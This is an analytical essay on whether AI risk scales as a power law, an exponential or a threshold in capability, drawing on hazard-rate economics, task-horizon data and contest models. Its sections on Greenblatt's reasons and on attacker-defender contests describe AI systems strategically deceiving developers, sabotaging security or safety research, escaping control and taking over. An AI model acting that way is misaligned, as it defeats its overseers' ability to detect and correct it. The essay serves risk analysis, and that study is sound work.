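# Does AI Risk Grow as a Power of Capability? Theory, Data and the Limits of Both

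## What it means for risk to grow as a power of capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more each year, and many researchers, companies and governments expect the danger from them to rise too. They agree much less about how steeply it will rise. Some speak as if risk were proportional to capability, so that a system twice as capable is twice as dangerous. Others have in mind a power law, in which risk is proportional to capability raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of two, doubling capability makes risk four times as large. Some expect risk to rise exponentially, and others expect it to barely rise until systems reach some critical level, then rise sharply.

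The shape of the curve matters because people use it to extrapolate. Nobody can yet observe a system ten times as capable as today's best, so any figure for its risk comes from extending a curve beyond the systems that exist. Suppose risk doubles when capability doubles from today's level. On a straight line through those two points, a system ten times as capable has ten times today's risk. On an exponential curve through them, it has 512 times today's risk. A government deciding what to spend on precautions would plan very differently under the two curves, as would a company choosing the capability level at which its stronger safeguards begin.

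### Capability, harm, risk and exposure

Capability means what an AI system can do at its best, judged by a stated measure. One measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Another is the score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. Much recent discussion uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it as the length of software task that a system completes with 50 percent probability, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. They estimate a time horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

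Harm is damage that has already happened, measured in deaths, injuries, money or incidents. Risk is the harm expected over a stated period, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 500 people contributes 0.5 expected deaths, the same as a 50% chance of an accident that kills one person.

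A risk estimate means little without a time period, because risk accumulates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of how to pace AI development, uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, it rises more and more slowly as the cumulative hazard keeps doubling. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and doubling that hazard raises the chance only to about 94 percent. The probability of a disaster can therefore follow a rising power law only while it is small, though the hazard behind it may follow one for longer.

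Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in users, queries, tasks or miles, and it determines how many chances the system has to do harm. Suppose a model makes one harmful error per million queries and answers a billion queries a month, so it makes 1,000 harmful errors a month. If its successor errs half as often but gets four billion queries a month because people like it better, harmful errors rise to 2,000. Risk to society has doubled even though risk per query has halved. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which raises the stakes when they fail, but that these models are also more accurate and robust. They thought a lack of data made it impossible to tell which tendency outweighed the other. Anyone who proposes a curve relating risk to capability therefore has to say whether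 exposure stays fixed along it or grows with capability.

### Four curves

C stands for capability and R for risk, in units that make both equal 1 for today's best system. The table below uses invented numbers to show the shapes, and the letters k, a, b, r, J, s and T are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Risk at C = 2 | Risk at C = 10 | Effect of doubling capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R = kC | 2 | 10 | Risk doubles |
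| Power law (exponent a = 2) | R = kC^a | 4 | 100 | Risk multiplies by 2^a, whatever the starting point |
| Exponential | R = ke^(bC) | 2 | 512 | Risk multiplies by e^(bC), a factor that grows with the starting point |
| Threshold | R = r + J/(1 + e^(−s(C − T))) | 1 | 1,001 | Almost none, unless the doubling reaches T |

If risk is a power of capability, the exponent gives roughly the percentage change in risk for a 1 percent change in capability. Risk is proportional to capability when the exponent is 1 and grows with its square when the exponent is 2, so people who hold these two views disagree only about the exponent's value. Risk rises more slowly than capability if the exponent is between 0 and 1, and more capable systems are safer if it is negative.

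Under a power law, a given proportional increase in capability always multiplies risk by the same factor, so the step from 1 to 2 multiplies risk by as much as the step from 5 to 10. Under an exponential curve, each added unit of capability multiplies risk by the same factor, so the five-unit step from 5 to 10 multiplies risk by much more than the one-unit step from 1 to 2. In the table's exponential example, the shorter step doubles risk and the longer one multiplies it by 32.

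In the threshold row, the critical level T is six times today's capability, and risk rises steeply there (s = 4). Risk barely changes between C = 1 and C = 3, grows about five hundredfold between 3 and 6, and doubles between 6 and 12. Someone who had data only from the flat part would conclude that capability does not affect risk.

The exponent of a real curve can change along its length. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, uses a local exponent, the slope at a single point when both axes are logarithmic. For the exponential curve in the table, the local exponent is about 0.7 at today's capability and about 7 at ten times that level. The local exponent also changes when risk is a sum of different power laws. Suppose nine tenths of today's risk comes from a kind of harm that grows in proportion to capability and one tenth from a kind that grows as the cube of capability. The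 local exponent is 1.2 today and about 2.8 at ten times the capability, where the cubic part far outweighs the other. Canale proves that when several power laws with fixed exponents add up, the local exponent of the total never falls as scale increases, so a fit to small models will tend to understate how steep the curve is for large ones.

### Curves and tails

"Power law" has a second common meaning, which describes the sizes of events rather than the effect of capability. Event sizes have a power-law tail when the chance that an event exceeds size x falls as x^−α, where α is positive. Earthquakes, for example, become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, but very large ones still happen and release most of the energy.

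A power-law curve, by contrast, links one quantity to another. Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia, a family of open language models of graded sizes, which other researchers had trained to resist adversarial inputs. The computing effort needed to bring the success rate of attacks under 10 percent grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. (This is a power law in the effort of defence. It does not measure harm.)

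The sizes of AI incidents could have a power-law tail even if capability never changed, so a heavy tail in accident records is no evidence that risk grows as a power of capability. Risk could also grow as the square of capability even if every incident were the same size. A heavy tail does make risk harder to estimate. If the smallest event has size m, the average event has size αm/(α − 1), which is 2m when α is 2 and 11m when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless one assumes a limit on the size of a disaster, and expected harm then depends on that limit. When α is close to 1, a few rare events can account for most of the risk, and a decade of records may include none of them.

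### How the yardstick changes the curve

Saying that risk grows as a power of capability requires a scale on which one system can be twice as capable as another, and not every measure provides one. Lewis's essay *General capability* (2026) compares the problem to temperature. Degrees Celsius have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful. Training compute and time horizon also have true zeros, so ten times the operations or ten times the minutes is a meaningful ratio. A benchmark score of zero doesn't mean zero capability, since a system that gets nothing right on a hard test may still be able to do a good deal. For the same reason, someone who gets six answers out of ten right is not 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

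Composite indices are further from having meaningful ratios. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (unrelated to the α of the tails above) measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. It then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit about 1,300 scores. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by a constant and dividing every α by it, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Epoch AI chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150, which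 makes GPT-5 look 15 percent more capable. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 has 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have 1.81 and 1.97, which makes GPT-5 look 46 or 35 percent more capable. These percentages depend on where the zero was put, so none of them measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

An exponential curve stays exponential when the index is shifted or stretched. A shift changes only the constant in front of the exponential, and a stretch changes only the growth rate. A power law does not keep its form under a shift, because (C + 20)^2 is not a constant times C^2. So if the index has an arbitrary zero, "risk doubles every so many points" has a definite meaning, but "risk grows as the square of capability" does not.

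The same data can fit both descriptions. Suppose risk grows as the square of time horizon, and an imaginary index gains 10 points each time the time horizon doubles.

| Time horizon | Index | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 110 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 120 | 16 |
| 8 hours | 130 | 64 |

The same risk grows as a power law with exponent 2 when plotted against time horizon, and exponentially when plotted against the index, quadrupling with every 10 points.

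The ten points are a round figure, but the relation is realistic. Ho and colleagues found that time horizon rises exponentially with their capability score (R² = 0.85). Epoch AI reports that when its index launched, a rise of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of time horizon. If risk grew as the square of time horizon, it would therefore quadruple about every 5 points on that index. A power law in one measure and an exponential in another may be the same forecast, so people who disagree about which is right may still predict the same risk for every system.

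Switching between two measures of capability can also change the exponent, even if both have a true zero. For example, if time horizon grew as the square root of training compute (an assumption made only to illustrate the arithmetic), risk that grew as the square of time horizon would grow in direct proportion to compute.

Equal ratios can also differ in how hard they are to achieve, even on a scale with a true zero. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the systems than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If harm varies smoothly with the difficulty of what a system can do, a plot of harm against task length would have a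 kink.

Lewis goes further and doubts that any current measure spaces systems correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that, taken literally, these figures make that one update a larger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. The steps of the Epoch index look more sensible, but they depend on the assumed S-shape, and other shapes can fit the scores about as well. On this view, the measures can rank systems but can't show how far apart they are. If so, the claim that more capable systems carry more risk can still be true or false on any measure that ranks them correctly, but a claim about an exponent applies only to the measure used to compute it.

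### Claims about the shape

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made an early prediction, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, that AI failures and deliberate malicious incidents would increase "in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". Their evidence was a list of sixteen failures from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from the last two years of that period. The failures ranged from a phone assistant that began to address its user as "Ambulance" to an industrial robot that killed a man. They saw an exponential trend in the list, but it was a trend over time. They did not score the capability of any of the systems or fit a curve of failures against capability.

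Read literally, the prediction implies that risk grows as the square of capability. If frequency and severity each rise in proportion to capability, a tenfold gain in capability multiplies each by ten and their product, risk, by a hundred. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker do not draw this conclusion. They also warn that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery, which fits a threshold better than a linear relationship. By "proportionate" they probably meant little more than that frequency and severity rise along with capability.

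Gan gives a specific formula in which capability runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the hazard added per unit of capability grows exponentially and is nine times as high at 1 as at 0, so three quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the range. Gan chose the exponential form and scaled it to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that going from 0 to 1 at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and says that such numbers are not estimates. As with any index, the form also depends on how one spaces the milestones between 0 and 1.

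Other researchers argue that capability alone does not determine the level of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A successful cyberattack, for example, depends on the model's skill, an attacker who wants to use it, a target, and the target's defences. Heim and Koessler also call the relation between capability and risk uneven, citing the number and willingness of malicious actors and how well institutions cope with attacks. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject the formula "more capable AI, greater danger". They note that researchers have not agreed on a single measure of capability, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. They also oppose using one equation to cover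 misuse, loss of control and careless deployment.

These objections are strong against a single curve for all AI risk, but weaker against a curve for one kind of harm, measured in one way, with the attackers, defences and amount of use held fixed. Such a curve may well exist for, say, fraud or network intrusion, and its exponent need not match the exponent for any other harm. Jackson and colleagues report that AI adds to cyber risk in some scenarios by making each step of an attack more likely to succeed, and in others by letting one attacker make more attempts or by enabling novices who could not have attacked before.

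## Theories in which risk rises smoothly with capability

The simplest reason to expect a power law for a single kind of harm is that the harm is a product of several quantities, each of which changes as systems improve.

### How exponents add

The risk from an AI system that does work for people, measured as expected harm per year, is the product of four quantities: the number of actions it takes, the share of those actions it is permitted to take unchecked, the chance that an unchecked action fails, and the average damage per failure. If each quantity is a power of capability, risk is too, and its exponent is the sum of theirs, since C^a × C^b = C^(a+b). With invented exponents of 1 for the number of actions, 0.5 for the unchecked share, −1.5 for the failure rate and 1 for damage, the exponent for risk is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.

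| Quantity | Exponent | Capability doubles | Capability grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 1 | × 2 | × 10 |
| Permissions | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 |
| Damage per failure | 1 | × 2 | × 10 |
| Failure rate | −1.5 | × 0.35 | × 0.032 |
| Risk | 1 | × 2 | × 10 |

In this example, a system ten times as capable fails about a thirtieth as often per action but still poses ten times the risk. The result depends heavily on how fast failures fall. If the failure rate fell with the inverse cube of capability, the exponents would sum to −0.5, and each doubling of capability would cut risk by 29 percent. The effects cancel when the failure exponent is −2.5, so that failures per action fall by 82 percent with every doubling. Heim and Koessler could not tell whether wider use outweighs greater reliability, so they were in effect unsure whether this sum is positive or negative. Experiments can measure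 how failure rates differ between models, but the other exponents depend largely on where people choose to use the systems and how closely they watch them.

If several quantities each follow a power law, so does their product. If one of them instead grows exponentially, or jumps at some level of capability, the product does too. Some power laws also have to end because the quantity has a maximum. Suppose people leave 10 percent of a system's actions unchecked today, and that share grows as capability to the power 0.5. The share reaches 100 percent when the system is a hundred times as capable. It can't grow after that, so the exponent of the product drops from 1 to 0.5.

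The quantities also aren't independent. People hand over more work and check less of it partly because failures have become rare, so a fall in the failure rate can raise use and permissions. Multiplying averages also understates the expected loss if failures are more common on the tasks where they do the most damage. Suppose one task in a hundred fails, and a failure costs $100 on half of all tasks and $1,900 on the other half. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by the average cost of $1,000 gives an expected loss of $10 per task. If every failure happens on the costly half, the expected loss is $19 per task.

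### Greenblatt's three reasons

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He argues that more capable systems are more likely to be seriously misaligned and better able to cause damage, and that people will use them more and give them more permissions.

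Serious misalignment here means that a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them, and nobody notices or trains this away. Greenblatt thinks this becomes more likely as systems get better at reasoning in ways people can't read. He also expects future gains to come increasingly from reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks, and from designs in which a model carries its reasoning forward as numbers instead of text. These are all arguments about how companies will build future systems, and he grants that it isn't obvious how much of those systems' reasoning will be hidden rather than readable.

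If he is right, the failure exponent is negative for ordinary mistakes, which become rarer as capability grows, and positive for deliberate sabotage, which becomes more common. Replacing −1.5 with +0.5 in the example above gives sabotage a total exponent of 3. If sabotage made up 1 percent of risk today, it would make up about half of it at ten times the capability.

Greenblatt reports that, when he wrote, companies kept AI out of the highest-stakes settings, usually limited what it could do, and had people check its output, especially where a mistake would have serious consequences. He attributes this mostly to the systems not being good enough yet. This describes practice at only one time, so it can't be used to estimate an exponent. The rest of what he says about use and permissions is a forecast that companies will run powerful systems autonomously, at massive scale and with broad permissions,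 because doing so will be very productive.

The argument about damage rests on how hard the harmful tasks are. A model in normal use might slowly sabotage a company's computer security or safety research. A more capable model has a better chance of escaping the company's control, although control measures can raise the skill it needs. Taking over the world would require out-competing humans, which would be hard for an AI even if its developer were reckless and escape were easy.

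If risk is a product of several factors, it stays small as long as any one of them is small enough. Greenblatt therefore expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before overall risk is high, because the systems would still lack the permissions and skills to do much harm. He is less sure of this order if models keep reasoning in readable text, since misalignment might then become plausible only at very high capability. He expects risk to rise rapidly around the point where AI can replace much of human cognitive labour, and gives some very uncertain numbers but no formula. Such a rise could come from a power law with a large exponent, an exponential or a threshold.

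### A hazard function with constant exponents

Two economists have written down an explicit power law, though for technology in general and not for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study existential catastrophes, which kill everyone or do equally complete and permanent damage to human welfare. Their formula for the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ is the hazard rate and δ̄ is a constant that sets its scale. A is the level of technology, expressed as the most consumption it could provide. The policy variable x is the share of that consumption which society keeps. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for things such as pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods.

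The model requires β > α > 0 and β > 1. A positive α means that better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. The paper assumes this as a concession to its opponents, who argue that progress has made the world more dangerous and would go on doing so without a change in policy. Because β is larger than α, society can lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its gains from new technology into safety. If β were no larger than α, avoiding catastrophe would require consumption to fall towards zero. With β above 1, safety efforts have diminishing returns. When β is 2, for instance, giving up the first tenth of consumption cuts the hazard by 19 percent, and later tenths cut it by less.

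The table shows what society can choose after technology doubles, assuming α = 1, β = 2 and a starting value of 1 for everything else.

| Share of consumption kept (x) | Hazard | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When A doubles, a society that sacrifices nothing doubles both its consumption and its hazard. Cutting x to 0.71 halves x², which offsets the doubling of A, so the hazard stays the same while consumption rises 41 percent. At any x between 0.5 and 0.71, people are both richer and safer than before.

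Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the model illustrative, and the constant exponents are assumptions. They chose the values 1 and 2 partly to make a clear graph. They check β against an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think that $400 billion of well-aimed spending over a decade would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Because $400 billion is about 0.06 percent of the decade's consumption, this estimate implies a β above 86. The check doesn't cover α, and they note that it doesn't show whether a constant exponent is reasonable in general.

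α is the exponent on feasible consumption, so even a well-measured α would not be the exponent on AI capability. Suppose that doubling some measure of AI capability raised feasible consumption by 7 percent. With α = 1, the hazard would also rise by 7 percent, and the exponent on the AI measure would be about 0.1.

### Why risk might rise and then fall

The model's planner chooses x to maximise expected well-being, and may discount the future heavily. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up none of it and the hazard rises as A^α. As they grow richer, they value each further gain in consumption less and survival more. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls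 as countries get richer.

The fall in x depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1.5, a standard figure in economics, and α = 1 and β = 2 as before, x eventually falls as A^(−0.6). The hazard then changes as A^(1 − 2 × 0.6) = A^(−0.2), so each doubling of technology lowers it by about 13 percent. Someone who plotted hazard against technology would find an exponent of 1 before the turn and −0.2 long after it, even though α was 1 throughout, because the measured exponent equals α only if policy stays fixed.

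In the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year from 1949, and the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks just under 0.2 percent around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on. The simulation uses a γ greater than 1. If γ were 1 or less, even the best policy would not reduce the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

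The planner in this simulation spends nothing on safety until risk peaks, which hardly fits the last century. In a modified formula, the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, so safety spending and the hazard can rise together for a while. Another variant assumes redundant safeguards, each of which cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Risk again rises and then falls, but it eventually declines by 1 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent in the original. The rise and fall in risk is less sensitive to the choice of formula than the exponents are.

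There are some real-world signs of such a turn towards safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy. But climate change does visible and growing damage, so this evidence may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 version of the model. An online *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward* explains that this version made consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model withstands his criticism. Technology now raises the hazard directly, but the model still assumes that giving up consumption lowers it. If the danger lay in knowledge that anyone could use, such as how to make a pathogen, even giving up a lot of consumption might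 lower the hazard only slightly, and β could be smaller than α.

### Poor or late policy

Risk falls only if somebody acts. If x stayed at 1 forever, the hazard would rise without limit and catastrophe would be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The hazard is A · x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

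Delay raises the risk of catastrophe even if action eventually comes. If the world in the main simulation kept x at 1 for 35 years after the best time to start cutting it, the hazard would double, and the chance of catastrophe during those years would be about 8.5 percent. It would be at most 6 percent if the cuts started on time.

AI may leave far less time to react. In Gan's scenario, development lasts 18 months, and in month 13 the hazard passes a regulator's ceiling of about 5 percent a month. On Gan's figures, a lab that waited until then and put all its computing power into safety research would need about another year to learn enough to keep the final model under the ceiling, but its original schedule would have left only five months.

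Companies may also have reasons to choose a worse policy than any planner would. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but it can make the result more or less dangerous, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. The same technology can therefore carry different risks in different markets.

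### Speed as well as level

Faster progress can be safer even when the hazard rises with technology. If the danger comes from technologies that already exist, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. In the 2024 simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

Developing something new may also be dangerous in itself, such as training a model whose properties nobody knows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Suppose ζ is 2 and progress becomes twice as fast. The yearly hazard quadruples and the time spent at each level halves, so the total risk of getting from one level to the next doubles. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, and if ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer, as long as policy does not respond. When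 ζ is not 1, two routes to the same level of technology can carry different total risks, so a curve based on capability alone omits the effect of speed.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same split to AI and adds that slowing down also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level. Whether this outweighs the longer exposure to existing models depends on how productive safety research is.

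The 2024 paper focused on whether faster progress lowers total risk. In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which growth rate minimises that risk, and conclude that this rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They criticise earlier work for treating a halt as perfectly safe even though dangerous technologies already exist. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, growth can be too fast as well as too slow if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

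## Theories in which risk jumps at a threshold

Risk can jump even if AI systems improve smoothly. There are three arguments for expecting this. First, a harmful project may fail unless every step succeeds. Second, the outcome of a conflict can depend on which side is stronger, so a small gain in strength can change who wins. Third, some processes sustain themselves once they pass a critical point, as a nuclear chain reaction does.

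### Projects in which every step has to work

Suppose breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ends the attempt. An AI system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 1 percent of its attempts, because 0.8^20 is about 0.01. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Nearly all of the rise in its success rate comes after it can already do each step 80 percent of the time.

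The same reasoning works with time horizons. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The time horizon H is then a half-life, because every further H hours halves the chance of success. A task of L hours succeeds with probability 2^(−L/H). The table shows the results for a harmful project that would take a skilled human 32 hours, if risk is proportional to the chance of success.

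| Time horizon | Chance of success | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 5.5 |
| 8 hours | 6% | 2.8 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1.4 |
| 32 hours | 50% | 0.7 |
| 64 hours | 71% | 0.3 |
| 128 hours | 84% | 0.2 |

The local exponent is (32/H) × ln 2, so it halves whenever the time horizon doubles. Someone with data only on systems with horizons near 8 hours would see a power law with an exponent close to 3. Extending that power law to 64 hours would give a success probability of about 20, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Someone who compared horizons of 4 and 32 hours would see the success probability jump from almost nothing to 50 percent and might call it a threshold. Above 64 hours, the actual curve looks like a plateau.

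Total risk may not have a threshold even if each project does. On the same formula, a 4-hour project reaches a 50 percent chance of success at a 4-hour horizon, and a 400-hour project does so at a 400-hour horizon. If the possible harmful projects differ widely in length, their jumps are spread over many horizons and overlap, so the total may rise smoothly.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

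Ord tested the idea on METR's results for 170 tasks. If the failure rate is constant, a system's 80 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time) should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80 percent horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, while the theory predicts about 3 times.

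Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible formula had convinced him that systems become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The formula adds a parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during the task and above 1 if it rises. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI systems, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37.

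With k = 0.6, the chance of completing the 32-hour project is 2^(−(32/H)^0.6). That is 20 percent at a horizon of 8 hours, 35 percent at 16, 50 percent at 32 and 63 percent at 64. The local exponent at 8 hours is about 1, compared with 2.8 under a constant failure rate, so the chance rises much less steeply with the horizon. The two formulas differ most for weaker systems. At a one-hour horizon, the chance is one in four billion with a constant failure rate and one in 256 with k = 0.6.

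Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve can't show how failure rates change within a task, because it compares different tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1 percent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 percent chance. Average success is about 75 percent on one-hour tasks, 62 percent on two-hour tasks, 51 percent on four-hour tasks and 46 percent on eight-hour tasks. The decline slows as if systems became more reliable as a task went on, but the failure rate within each task is constant. Zhao proves that failure rates that rise within every task could also produce the same curve.

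Zhao also ran an experiment with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempted 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same problem continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and problems twice as long, the drop was 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop for both models. On at least some problems, failures also built up faster in the second half of a run than in the first.

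METR ran many of its tasks several times, and Zhao used the repeated runs to separate the effect of task difficulty from changes in the failure rate. Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate declines. For some leading models the results suggest that it rises, but only if the early steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short one. The arithmetic experiment shows that this assumption can be false.

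*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) had already found rising error rates in another artificial task. Models received a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had to keep a running total as new words came in. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, almost never erred on the first turn, but its chance of still having made no mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

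These experiments leave open the possibility of a curve much steeper than the one Ord now favours, though they don't show what happens in METR's tasks, let alone in a real attack. If k were 1.5 for the 32-hour project, the chance of success at an 8-hour horizon would be 0.4 percent, and the local exponent at that horizon would be about 8.

### Partial success and repeated attempts

An attempt can do damage without reaching the end, as when intruders copy a hospital's records but fail to shut down its computers. The chain argument treats such attempts as harmless. With a constant failure rate, a system with an 8-hour horizon gets through 34 percent of the 32-hour project on average before it fails or finishes, and one with a 64-hour horizon gets through 85 percent. This eightfold gain in time horizon would multiply damage by 2.5 if damage were proportional to progress, but by 11 if only complete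 successes did damage.

Attackers can also try again, which raises a 6 percent chance of success to 48 percent over ten independent attempts. And people can check a system's work along the way. When Zhao restarted the arithmetic problems at step 25 with the correct value, the failure rate fell back to that of a short problem.

An accomplice could split the 32-hour project into four 8-hour pieces and have the system repeat each piece until the result is correct. A system with an 8-hour horizon would need about two tries per piece, or eight in all. Without the accomplice, it would complete the project about once in 16 full attempts. Splitting the project works only if the accomplice can recognise a correct result and failed attempts don't alert anyone. The chain argument is therefore most convincing for harms that have no effect until they are complete and that allow the attacker only one attempt.

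### Contests between attackers and defenders

Under a standard formula for contests, the attacker wins with probability C^m/(C^m + D^m), where C is the attacker's capability, D is the defender's, and m measures how far skill outweighs luck. When m is 1, an attacker half as capable as the defender wins a third of the time, and one twice as capable wins two thirds of the time. When m is 10, those chances are 0.1 percent and 99.9 percent.

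If the defender's capability stays fixed, the local exponent is m times the attacker's chance of losing. With m = 10, it is about 10 when the attacker is far behind, 5 when the two sides are equal, and close to 0 when the attacker is far ahead. A contest can therefore look like a steep power law, a threshold or a plateau, as a chain of steps can.

Arguments about an AI takeover often depend on whether AI could out-compete humans. Greenblatt, for example, thinks takeover would be hard because an AI would have to do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more pessimistic argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is enough for a takeover that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, and that how long this takes matters little to the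 outcome.

But defenders use AI too. If D grows in proportion to C, the attacker's chance of winning never changes. If D grows as C^0.8, the ratio of C to D grows only as C^0.2, so with m = 10 a weak attacker's chance of winning grows as C^2 instead of C^10. Defenders may also adopt new systems later than attackers. If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, a fixed delay leaves defenders at a fixed disadvantage, so the delay raises the risk but does not make it keep growing.

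Differences among defenders also smooth the curve. A large bank can resist attackers that a village school cannot, so their thresholds lie far apart. These replies apply less well to a takeover by AI systems themselves. There might be only one such contest, with no others to average it against. Humans might also rely for their defence on AI systems that side with the attacker.

### Processes that sustain themselves

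Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress with nuclear fission. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows until something stops it if the average is more than one. A little extra uranium can move this average from just below one to just above it, although each atom splits exactly as before.

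If each event triggers r others on average and r is below 1, the expected total number of events, counting the first, is 1/(1 − r). That is 2 events when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When r is 1.01, the expected total has no limit, and the average number of events per generation grows 2.7-fold over 100 generations and about 21,000-fold over 1,000.

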